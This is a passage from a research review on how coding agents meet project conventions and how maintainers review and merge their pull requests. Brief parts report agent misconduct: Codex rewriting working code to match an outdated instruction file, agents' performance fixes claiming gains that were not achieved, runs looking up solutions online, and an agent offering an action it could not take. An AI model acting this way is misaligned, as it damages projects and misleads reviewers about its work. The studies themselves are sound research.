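SWE-CC covers only conventions that projects have documented. RepoNorm, a system built by He and colleagues, also infers conventions from the code. It lists the conventions before any task begins, so different agents can use the same list for many tasks.

The paper explains the method with Jinja's filters. A language model first reads the code in small pieces and records what each does. It finds that `first`, which returns the first item of a list, and `random`, which returns a random one, both return a special "undefined" value if the list is empty. From this it proposes the rule that any filter reducing a list to a single value returns "undefined" when the list is empty.

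RepoNorm then looks for counterexamples. It lists every function in the file that contains the filters, inspects all of them or a sample, and labels each one as supporting the rule, contradicting it, irrelevant or unclear. `last`, `min` and `max` also support the rule. But `sum` of an empty list is normally zero, and `join`, which strings items together, returns empty text. The model may narrow the rule once at this stage, and here it limits the rule to filters that select an item from the list, which excludes `sum` and `join`. RepoNorm doesn't count `min` and `max` as two independent cases, because they share a helper function.

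Finally, RepoNorm tests the narrowed rule against the current code again and, if a question remains, against the project's history. In this case, an earlier commit had moved the asynchronous version of `first` and kept its behaviour on empty lists, which suggests that the behaviour is deliberate. RepoNorm then accepts the rule, rejects it or leaves it for review. It writes accepted rules to a folder of text files arranged by the part of the project they govern. An agent about to edit the filters can open the page for that file and find the rule, its exceptions and the supporting code. RepoNorm also labels each rule as required by the project, recommended or merely observed in the code.

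He et al. tested RepoNorm on the 121 tasks that produced the Tiktoken and Jinja cases, using their own reference list of 160 conventions. The table separates contribution rules, such as those on tests, changelogs and documentation, from rules about how the program behaves.

| Model | Contribution rules followed, without → with RepoNorm | Behaviour rules followed, without → with RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|
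| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% → 49.2% | 96.5% → 96.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% → 43.4% | 94.8% → 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% → 33.3% | 87.6% → 90.3% |

All three models clearly improved on contribution rules, but the changes on behaviour rules are small enough that they could be due to chance. Documentation that another system had generated about the same projects brought no consistent improvement. It explained how the code worked, so the agent had to infer what a contributor must do. Agents with RepoNorm also completed more tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. Very few diffs passed every functional test and followed every convention. With DeepSeek, the best of the three models, the number rose from four to ten out of 121.

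These results are better evidence for collecting written rules than for inferring unwritten ones, because projects usually write down what they want in a changelog and the experiment didn't test the two parts of RepoNorm separately. The accepted rules fully covered only 35 of the 160 reference conventions. When a second model reviewed the doubtful candidates and accepted more of them, full coverage rose to 84, but the share of entries that were correct in every detail fell from 86 to 75 per cent. A wrong entry could lead an agent to enforce a convention the project does not have. Preparing a list took about nine minutes, and agents working with one used a third more tokens. A list can also go out of date as the project changes.

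### Rules taken from past reviews

Reviewers' comments also reveal unwritten rules, and two benchmarks draw on these comments. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) (a different team from RepoNorm's) built *SWE-Gate* from comments in which a reviewer had asked for something beyond a working fix. They used language models to find a place in another project where the same kind of requirement made sense, insert a bug there, and write one set of tests for the bug and another for the requirement. In one task, a function that exports tables to the statistics program Stata silently accepted a kind of number it could not store. The fix had to raise an error, and the reviewer's requirement was that the message name the offending type.

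The benchmark has 303 tasks in 75 Python projects. Four models produced 644 diffs that fixed the bug, and 221 of those (34 per cent) broke the reviewer's requirement, even though the agent had received it in writing. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, broke it in 30 per cent of its working fixes, and in 45 per cent when the researchers left the requirement out. All four models fixed fewer bugs when given the requirement, by 0.7 to 9.9 percentage points, though each model ran only once per task in each setting. The three stronger models had particular trouble with requirements to apply a fix beyond the reported case or to release files and connections after use.

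In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the SWE-SHIELD benchmark by linking 495 original tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro to 1,787 design requirements from the projects' past reviews. Such requirements can usually be met in more than one way, so three language models judged each diff by majority vote. Human experts agreed with 81 per cent of a sample of these verdicts. Depending on the agent, 33 to 50 per cent of diffs satisfied every applicable requirement.

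That range understates how often the agents met the requirements, because it counts diffs to which no requirement applied as not satisfying. Leaving those out, the best agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every requirement in 57 per cent of cases. Passing the tests was barely associated with meeting the design requirements. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, never exceeded 0.12. Passing tests therefore give a reviewer little reason to skip the design questions. When the agents received the requirements and revised their diffs, violations fell by up to about six percentage points, but all the models except GPT-5 then passed fewer tests.

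### Instruction files

Projects increasingly write their conventions down for agents in a file at the top of the repository, which the agent loads at the start of a session. The file is usually called AGENTS.md, a name many tools share, or CLAUDE.md, which is specific to Claude Code. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) covers 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories, checked in October 2026. At least one of the two files was present in 26.3 per cent of them, and in 59.6 per cent of the most popular. The typical set of instructions is about 800 words long. Zarzycki used language models to classify the contents and found rules on code conventions in 74 per cent of the sets, and a rule that the agent verify its work before declaring it done in half. Most of the individual instructions (74 per cent) include no reason.

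These files do not clearly help agents solve tasks. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. With the file, the agents solved 2.4 percentage points more of the tasks, which could easily be chance, and costs rose by up to 19 per cent. Model-written files raised costs by about as much and, if anything, slightly lowered success. But the agents did follow instructions about tools. They ran `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

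That study measured success by whether tests passed, so a file that got an agent to write every required changelog entry would have earned no credit for it. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for unusual conventions and leaving out what the README already covers. They found that overviews of the code did not help agents locate the relevant files sooner, which supports this advice.

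In real projects, compliance is uneven. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote scripts to check the testable instructions in such files and ran them on 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories. Agents complied more often than not, but followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never. The commits do not show whether an agent obeyed the file or would have done the same without it. Still, a maintainer may be able to tell from a few recent pull requests which instructions agents ignore.

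*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that an instruction file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it. A missed rule may therefore go unnoticed unless the project also has a linter or another check. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) summarises an experiment with ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks that run outside the model. Agents complied with 88.3 per cent of the rules under this system, compared with 67.0 per cent when the same rules were only in the prompt. When a script can test a rule, it is better to run the script as well as include the rule in the instruction file.

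Agents can also do harm by following outdated instructions. In another experiment from *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Xu and Wu gave Claude Code and Codex instruction files that no longer matched the code. The agents followed the outdated file in about 90 per cent of choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Somebody therefore has to maintain the instruction file along with the code.

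### Whether conventions are only taste

A contributor whose working fix is sent back over the tense of its commit message may fairly call the rule a matter of taste. Of the 823 rules in SWE-CC, only 12 closely resemble a rule from another project, and some contradict each other. Django's convention is to write commit messages in the past tense, while most projects use the imperative, and neither can be better for software in general. Maintainers also don't always enforce their own standards. Yu and colleagues found that some accepted human fixes didn't meet the requirements from their projects' reviews.

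An arbitrary choice can still be worth keeping once people rely on it. Django's commit messages carry a ticket number in a fixed place, so a maintainer can trace any line of code to the discussion behind it. This depends on everyone using the same format. A contributor who prefers another one loses little by complying, but refusing makes the history harder for others to trace. If nobody relies on a rule any more, the project should drop it. Giving the reason beside each rule would help, since new contributors and agents can't otherwise tell whether the rule protects something or is only a habit.

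The objection fails altogether for conventions that protect behaviour. Half of the tasks in SWE-Gate involve how a program reports errors, and nearly half involve the form or type of its data, which other programs may depend on. He and colleagues give an example from Pydantic, a library that checks the structure of data. A contributor added a useful option by changing the format in which the library describes data internally. The code worked, but a reviewer pointed out that the format was public, so the change would break code written for the old one. The contributor added a new parameter instead. A test of the new option would pass with either design, but the first would be a bug to anyone whose program stopped working after an upgrade.

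One Django function locks a file so that two processes cannot write to it at once. If another process already holds the lock, Python raises `BlockingIOError`, a type of `OSError`, which also covers faults such as an invalid file handle. Reviewers had required the function to catch only `BlockingIOError`. According to Yu and colleagues, agents consistently miss this requirement, and the diff in their paper catches every `OSError`. The rest of the program would then treat a real fault as a lock held by another process, so a rule that looks like a style preference affects whether anyone finds out about the fault.

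Another Django bug took nearly ten years to settle. A database query returned duplicate results, and a developer added `distinct()` to remove them. The tests passed and the project accepted the change. Others then found that it failed on PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports, and reversed it. The issue stayed open until reviewers of a new pull request compared three solutions and chose a different kind of query, `Exists()`. When Yu and colleagues gave the original bug report to an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, the agent also added `distinct()`, and its patch passed every test in the benchmark.

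## Whether maintainers accept AI-written changes

Maintainers weigh both correctness and project fit when they decide whether to merge a pull request. Some researchers have studied this decision using diffs that agents wrote for an experiment, and others have counted how often projects accepted agents' real pull requests. Acceptance rates are much higher in real projects than in the experiments, partly because a developer often filters the agent's work before anyone else sees it.

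### METR's blinded review

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 diffs that AI agents had written for tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The diffs had already passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the maintainers were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one was from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one was from the testing framework pytest. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

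Of the 296 diffs, 265 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. METR added the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. This had happened on only one of the 27 tasks involved, so METR assumed in its main analysis that maintainers would reject every failing diff.

The maintainers worked on GitHub in a private copy of each project and did not know whether a person or an agent had written each diff. METR asked them to apply their usual standards but to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. The projects' automated checks could not run on the old code, so METR told the maintainers that the diffs had passed a set of tests. The maintainers accepted each diff or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection and estimated how close the diff was to being mergeable.

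Review is partly subjective, and a low acceptance rate for agents could mean that these maintainers were strict. METR therefore also gave them 47 human diffs that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, but they rated about 85 per cent, including many they rejected, as at least 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable.

METR uses the 68 per cent as a baseline and divides the agents' acceptance rate by it. Suppose an agent submits diffs for 100 tasks, 74 pass the hidden tests, and maintainers accept 34 of the 100. The unadjusted gap is 40 percentage points. The maintainers would accept only 68 of 100 human diffs, so the agent's acceptance rate is 34/68, or 50 per cent, of the human rate. The test score needs no adjustment because all the human diffs pass the tests, so the adjusted gap is 24 points.

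The gap averaged 24.2 points across the five models with the adjustment and 34.9 without it. METR's summary says that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the diffs that passed the tests. Agents still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests when METR counted every diff that a maintainer had rated more than 80 per cent complete as accepted, so disagreement over finishing touches does not explain the rejections.

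The size of the gap is uncertain because the baseline comes from only 47 diffs. Its sampling error is about 13 points either way, and METR's confidence intervals do not include this error. In the worked example, a true baseline of 55 per cent would shrink the gap to 12 points, and one of 81 per cent would widen it to 32. METR also notes that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human diffs. If that made them more lenient, the baseline is too high and the adjusted scores for agents are too low.

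Some rejected diffs did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more diffs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more cases where its code passed the tests but did not work. They accepted only a few more diffs from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, although more of its rejected diffs failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of Anthropic's models.

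METR does not conclude that agents cannot produce mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after review, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. Live checks with a linter might also have removed some style faults before a maintainer saw them. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and the results give little basis for predicting how the gap will change. It appeared to widen by 9.6 points a year, but that trend was only weakly significant and mostly disappeared when METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release.

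### How FrontierCode grades a diff

Recruiting maintainers to review every new model's code is slow and expensive. Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark instead grades code against criteria that maintainers wrote in advance. The first version has 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories, and Lu and colleagues report that the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

For each task, the maintainer divides the criteria into blockers and non-blockers. A blocker is a criterion that a diff must meet for them to merge it, and a diff can fail one through a wrong result, slow code or, in the C++ project described earlier, a warning half of which bypasses `LOG_WARNING()`. Non-blockers cover matters such as readability, which a maintainer might mention but let pass. A diff that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

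The score is therefore lower than the share of diffs that a maintainer would merge. Suppose an agent makes five attempts. Two fail a blocker and score zero, and the others meet 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the criteria by weight. The agent's score is 48 per cent, but its pass rate is 60 per cent. Cognition calculates the two figures separately, and only the pass rate measures mergeability directly.

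Some criteria limit the scope of a diff, for example by forbidding changes to certain files, capping the number of changed lines or requiring that the edit stay within one function. The thoroughness criteria described earlier can require wider changes, so the maintainer has to decide for each task how broad a good fix should be.

Tests cannot judge readability or design, so a language model scores the diff against the maintainer's written criteria, and the score must reach a set threshold. To check the criteria, each task's author tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution, wrote a valid alternative that should pass, and produced four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores distinguished them. These checks make the grading more credible, but it still can't penalise a fault that the maintainer didn't think of when writing the criteria, as the maintainer could in a live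 review.

Results from different versions and subsets are easy to confuse. The table gives the best score in each.

| Version and subset | Published | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Diamond (the 50 hardest tasks) | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| 1.0 Main (the 100 hardest, including Diamond) | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| 1.0 Extended (all 150) | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
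| 1.1, subset not named | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version gives a score of zero to any run that looked up the solution online, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from June. In its October comparison, Cognition does not say which subset its figures for 1.1 come from.

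Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6 per cent on version 1.1 to 45.5 per cent on version 2.0 because the newer test is harder. Version 2.0 draws on 55 per cent more repositories and has 43 per cent more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89 per cent more lines on average. Other models' scores fell further: GPT-6 Astra's from 53.3 to 42.8 per cent, Grok 4.7's from 47.6 to 28.6 and Kimi K3's from 44.2 to 17.7. The eight models compared were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 but are 28 points apart on 2.0, so similar results on smaller changes did not predict similar results on larger ones.

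Cognition sells Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents. In June it had no plans to publish the tasks, because models might then train on them, but withholding them also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. Its claim that its benchmark makes 81 per cent fewer grading errors than others rests on its own analysis. Each score comes from the model's best-performing reasoning setting, which users may not choose.

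### Large requests in company code

Changes in SWE-bench Verified are small, and the human diffs in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much larger tasks from the established code of Alibaba's shopping business. Its benchmark, PACE-Bench, has 43 tasks, and the median accepted change covered 1,465 lines in 15 files.

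Each task starts from a product requirements document, which sets out what the business wants. Liu and colleagues divided the 43 documents into 750 requirements, which experts from the business checked. A language model then read each agent's diff and rated every requirement as covered (full credit), partly covered (half credit) or missing (no credit). A delivery counted as complete if it earned at least 95 per cent of the weighted credit and no requirement was missing.

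The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, earned 78.1 per cent of the credit on average but completed only six of the 43 tasks (14.0 per cent). An agent can therefore do most of a large task and still leave work that a developer must finish before the change is usable. Most of the lost credit (72 per cent) was for code that the agent had not finished or had not connected to the rest of the program. For example, an agent may write a function to handle a new kind of request but not register it, so the program never calls it, even though a unit test of the function would pass.

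Scores seemed to depend more on the share of requirements that agents had to infer from the document than on the number of changed lines, which was barely related to the score. The eight main models averaged 75.0 per cent on tasks where agents had to infer fewer than a quarter of the requirements, and 56.8 per cent where they had to infer more than half. This finding is tentative because there were only 43 tasks, and it could still be due to chance once the researchers corrected for having examined twelve such factors.

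No maintainer accepted or rejected the agents' changes in this study, and the grader read the code without running it. The grader agreed with human annotators on 95.2 per cent of ratings. The changes that the company had accepted averaged 98.35 per cent, and experts confirmed that they did not fully meet 14 of the 750 requirements. Agents could not ask questions or respond to feedback. In 32 of the original jobs, the developer had clarified the request during a conversation with an agent. The benchmark put those clarifications into the document at the start, which helped the agents.

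Results also varied between runs. Qwen3.7-Max completed four of the 43 tasks in at least one of three runs, but only two in all three.

### How often projects merge agents' pull requests

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 567 GitHub pull requests labelled "Generated with Claude Code", from 157 projects, with 567 unlabelled ones by the same developers in the same projects. The projects merged 83.8 per cent of the labelled pull requests and 91.0 per cent of the others.

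Because the same people submitted both sets, differences in their standing with the project can't explain the gap, but differences in the work might, since the developers used Claude Code more for refactoring, tests and documentation. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9 per cent of the labelled ones and 58.5 per cent of the others were merged without revision. The labelled pull requests date from February to April 2025, just after Claude Code's release.

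These rates are far above those in METR's study because a pull request is usually not an agent's first attempt. The developer can throw away a bad diff, ask for another or repair it by hand, and none of this appears on GitHub.

The larger studies mostly use AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests from 2025. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) merged 71.5 per cent of 33,596 pull requests. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports higher merge rates from the same part of the dataset.

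| Submitted by | Merged, as a share of all pull requests (Ehsani and colleagues) | Merged, as a share of closed pull requests (Nakashima and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| People | not given | 82.6% |

The two studies count almost the same number of merged pull requests. Their merge rates differ because Ehsani and colleagues count pull requests that were still open as not merged, while Nakashima and colleagues leave them out. This choice alone changes Copilot's merge rate by 12 percentage points.

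Not counting open ones, projects merged about 77 per cent of all the agents' pull requests, but two thirds of these came from Codex, so the average mostly reflects Codex. Codex's rate is higher than the human one, but this doesn't mean it writes better code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) explain in *Will It Survive?* that a Codex user starts the task and reviews the result before opening a pull request, so failed attempts may never enter the data. Merge rates also vary with the type of work. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84 per cent of documentation changes, 64 per cent of bug fixes and 55 per cent of performance improvements.

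### Why studies disagree about rejections

Studies differ widely on why projects reject the remaining pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 717 closed pull requests by hand, 353 of them rejected, and attributed 35.7 per cent of the rejections to the agent. Two other studies attribute less than 5 per cent of rejections to the code.

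| Study | Agents' rejected pull requests | No review or no stated reason | Other work replaced it | Faulty or badly designed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 64.1% | 12.0% | 4.4% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 69.0% | 9.2% | 2.2% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 38% | 23% | 22% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33.1% | part of 31.2% for all workflow reasons | 35.7% |

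Sampling explains some of the disagreement. Watanabe and colleagues studied only Claude Code. Nakashima and colleagues took 109 rejected pull requests from each of five agents, plus 109 from people, so that each agent counts equally. Peralta and colleagues sampled the agents in proportion to their rejections, and Devin and Codex together make up three quarters of their cases. The mix of agents affects the reasons reported, because Devin can close its own pull requests after a week without activity. In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, inactivity accounted for 32.1 per cent of Devin's rejections and at most 3.7 per cent of any other agent's. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers only bug fixes and lists 12 causes, including failing tests and incomplete fixes.

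Many pull requests close without comment, and the studies label these differently. Ehsani and colleagues call 38 per cent of the pull requests in their sample abandoned by reviewers, because no person had meaningfully engaged with them. Watanabe and colleagues call a silent closure "unknown", as do Nakashima and colleagues. The developer who started the agent may have looked at the result, disliked it and closed the pull request without comment, so "abandoned" can wrongly suggest that maintainers neglected the work. Human pull requests often close silently too, and Nakashima and colleagues found no stated reason for 62.4 per cent of the rejected ones.

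The studies' results still differ when the silent cases are excluded. Faulty or badly designed code accounts for about 7 per cent of the remaining rejections in Nakashima et al., 12 per cent in Watanabe et al., 40 per cent in Ehsani et al. and 53 per cent in Peralta et al. The last two figures are probably higher because those studies treat a failed automated check as a cause of rejection, while the first two rely on what people wrote in the discussion. If a maintainer closes a pull request with a failing test and doesn't comment, the rejection is counted as a code problem under the check-based method and as having no recorded reason under the discussion-based one. Either could be wrong, because the maintainer may have closed it over the failing test or may never have wanted the feature.

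Developers open some pull requests with no intention of merging them. Watanabe and colleagues studied 92 rejected pull requests and found that developers had opened five of them only to run the project's automated checks. Nakashima and colleagues classed 2.9 per cent of the agents' rejected pull requests as experiments, including one whose author wrote that it was "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this". Ehsani and colleagues found some with "DO NOT MERGE" in the title. These pull requests lower the acceptance rate even though nobody turned down a contribution, and there are probably more among those closed without explanation. A project that wants to know how well an agent performs should record why it closes each pull request, even if only with a label.

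### What a merge proves about review

Maintainers also may not have reviewed the changes they merged. Peralta and colleagues found that 79.1 per cent of 364 merged pull requests had no visible exchange of feedback and no commits from a reviewer. This was true of 165 of the 167 Codex pull requests. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite an earlier study in which 61.4 per cent of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

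When a pull request is merged without comment, the record does not show whether a reviewer read the diff closely or nobody read it. Merge time does not show this either. The median merged pull request in the study by Watanabe and colleagues took 1.23 hours, which is ample time to read a small diff. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, and suggests that agents often receive well-defined tasks such as documentation updates.

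Even a substantive review may leave a pull request's main claim unchecked. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request in which Devin reported cutting the time to calculate free appointments in the scheduling program Cal.com from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Devin had added a test that failed if the calculation took more than two seconds. One maintainer suggested tightening the limit to one second, another approved the change, and the first merged it after 1.1 hours. Nobody reported repeating the measurement, and code more than ten times slower than claimed could have passed even with the one-second limit.

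Qi and colleagues then ran 30 merged performance fixes written by agents. Eighteen achieved the claimed improvement, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs that the tests did not cover. All 30 fixes changed a test, so they may not represent merged fixes in general.

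In the full set of 1,262 performance fixes, acceptance was more closely related to the agent's track record in the repository than to the content of the fix. Acceptance rose with that record, from between 31 and 37 per cent to 70 per cent. Qi and colleagues found no comparable difference in the type of fix, its description, its tests or its measurements. Maintainers have long trusted people with good records, which is reasonable when nobody has time to check everything. An agent's record is a weaker guide, because maintainers may not have reviewed its earlier merges carefully and the model behind it may since have changed.

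### What happens after the merge

Later bug fixes may reveal faults that reviewers missed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues took merged pull requests from early and mid-2025, in projects with at least 500 stars, and followed them for 30 days. They looked for later bug fixes that edited any of the same files and used a language model to judge whether each fix corrected the original change. Of the model's positive judgements that a person checked, 90 per cent were correct.

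A later bug fix touched the same files after 22.9 per cent of the agents' merges, but only 4.5 per cent had a fix that corrected the merged change itself. To compare agents with people fairly, the researchers restricted both groups to the same period, in which 3.7 per cent of agents' merges and 2.3 per cent of people's had such a fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

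The difference is modest, and part of it may come from the tasks, because the comparison does not adjust for the type or size of the change. Both rates are minimums because they exclude repairs made after 30 days or in other files, as well as plain reverts, in which a project undoes the merge. A high number of commits was a warning sign visible before merging. Among agents' pull requests in the same repository, one with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a fix. Reviewers could therefore look harder at changes that took the agent many commits.

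Other researchers measure how long merged lines last before somebody changes or deletes them. This measure includes reverts but doesn't separate them from ordinary edits. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025. They found no support for the idea that agents produce disposable code that projects soon rewrite. When every pull request was weighted equally, agents' lines were about 17 per cent less likely to change at any given moment than human lines in the same repositories. The difference was not significant when every line was weighted equally, because a few huge pull requests then dominated the results.

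The same team repeated the comparison with 88 combinations of methods in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, the result held up well. For Devin, it depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed Devin's code changing sooner than human code. But a single commit often changes many lines at once, and when they allowed for this, only three of the 22 did, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. They also re-examined Xia and Miller's finding that agents' code attracts more corrective changes, and found that it depended on how one decides which commits are corrections. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' count of fixes is firmer evidence on this point, because they checked whether each fix addressed the original change.

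Unneeded code can also last. The duplicate date parser in the library example would have needed no fix within 30 days, so it would count as a success in a study of fixes or survival.

Agents seem to leave many such duplicates. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents repeated the function of existing code in different words more than human developers did. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents a series of requests in one repository and recorded how much of the relevant existing code they read. The average fell from 83.6 per cent on the first request to 35.4 per cent on the fifth, and an agent can't deliberately reuse a function it hasn't found. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, reviewers' comments were less negative on agents' pull requests than on human ones, despite the extra duplication.

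## What human and AI reviewers find and miss

A reviewer has to think about code and cases that the diff doesn't show to spot a duplicate function or an untested input. The reviewer works out what the change is for, checks whether the code achieves it, and looks for anything missing. They also judge how well the change fits the project and how hard it will be to maintain.

Suppose the librarians ask for an email reminder three days before each book is due, and an agent submits this change:

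```diff
  jobs/reminders.py

+ def send_reminders(today):
+     for loan in loans_due_on(today + timedelta(days=3)):
+         send_email(loan.borrower.email, reminder_text(loan))
```

The code does what the librarians asked for, but a reviewer who knows the libraries will realise that a family with ten picture books gets ten emails. The function runs once a night, so if the server is down on Tuesday night, nobody whose books are due on Friday gets a reminder. Borrowers who have opted out of email may get one anyway. If the project already has a mail queue that retries failed messages, the new code should use it. No single line is wrong, so someone who only checked the diff line by line would approve it.

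Review also spreads knowledge of the code. Farrag summarises a 2013 study of reviews at Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird, which found that reviews transferred knowledge, increased team awareness and produced alternative solutions, and that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. Farrag also cites a 2009 study by Mäntylä and Lassenius, in which most of the defects reviewers found made code harder to understand or change but did not affect its visible behaviour. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 case study at Google among the research that links review to shared knowledge and project conventions. After an ordinary review, at least two people understand the new code, but if an agent wrote it and the submitter only skimmed it, the reviewer may be the only person who does.

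Human reviewers seem to ask fewer questions about agent-written code than about human-written code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations about particular lines of code in 300 GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. Questions meant to understand the change made up 31 per cent of people's opening comments on human-written code and 17 per cent on agent-written code. Reviewers may see little point in asking an agent why it did something.

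### What reviewers raise on agents' pull requests

Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, collected 19,450 comments on 3,177 pull requests written by AI agents. They derived 12 themes from recurring words and used a small language model to assign each comment to one theme. Its labels matched a human reader's on 79 per cent of 571 test comments, and it produced usable labels for 19,007 comments.

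| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Logic, correctness and features | 38.5% |
| Restructuring and redundant code | 14% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing part of the change | 10% |
| Tests | over 5% |
| Dependencies and imports | 3.3% |
| Security | 2.9% |
| Build and configuration | 2.5% |
| Performance | about 1% |
| Automated workflows for testing and release | 0.6% |
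| Command-line tools | rare |

Restructuring, documentation, style and unwanted edits together make up about 46 per cent of the comments, and a passing test suite is weak evidence about any of these. Comments on documentation and style were slightly more common on pull requests that projects later merged, probably because reviewers polish work they intend to accept. Security was the leading theme on 5.6 per cent of rejected pull requests and 3.1 per cent of merged ones.

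Haider and Zimmermann did not compare these comments with comments on human-written code, so the shares don't show what agents do worse than people. They also don't describe removing bot comments, so some of the comments may come from AI reviewers. Most pull requests by agents are missing from the data because nobody commented on them. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no recorded review comments on 90.6 per cent of the pull requests it covered.

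Discussions of agents' code tend to run longer than discussions of human-written code. Zhong and colleagues found about 1.97 comments per conversation on agents' code and 1.76 on human-written code, a difference of 11.8 per cent. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes to a separate pull request. The agent offered to create it, then said it could not. The reviewer asked it to mention such limits before making an offer.

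Watanabe and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between Claude Code's pull requests and human ones in how often developers revised them or how much work the revisions took. The two studies differed in who submitted the code. Zhong and colleagues counted code as agent-written only if the agent's own account had submitted it, so the reviewer was often talking to the agent. In the Claude Code study, developers submitted the pull requests and could answer questions themselves.

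### When missing information shifts work to the reviewer

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries on what makes an AI-authored pull request worth reviewing. About half the respondents had reviewed more than 40 such pull requests. Before starting a review, 66.5 per cent wanted the tests or other automated checks to have passed, 56.9 per cent wanted a clear description, and 41.8 per cent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2 per cent said they applied the same entry criteria to everyone.

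The most common reason to postpone or skip a review was a vague or generic AI-written description, which 64.9 per cent of respondents selected. Behaviour changes without tests and very large pull requests that the author had not split up tied for second, at 51.0 per cent each. Unfamiliar code that came without context or a reason for the change followed at 46.4 per cent.

Rahman and colleagues call the resulting burden "reviewability debt". A pull request can look finished and still leave the reviewer with work that the author would normally have done. One respondent complained of being treated as "a human debugger to clean up after their bot". If the description doesn't explain the purpose of the change, the reviewer has to work it out from the issue and the surrounding code. If the author tested only the obvious case, the reviewer has to think of the others and perhaps run them. If no person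 can explain the code, colleagues may later turn to the reviewer with questions about it.

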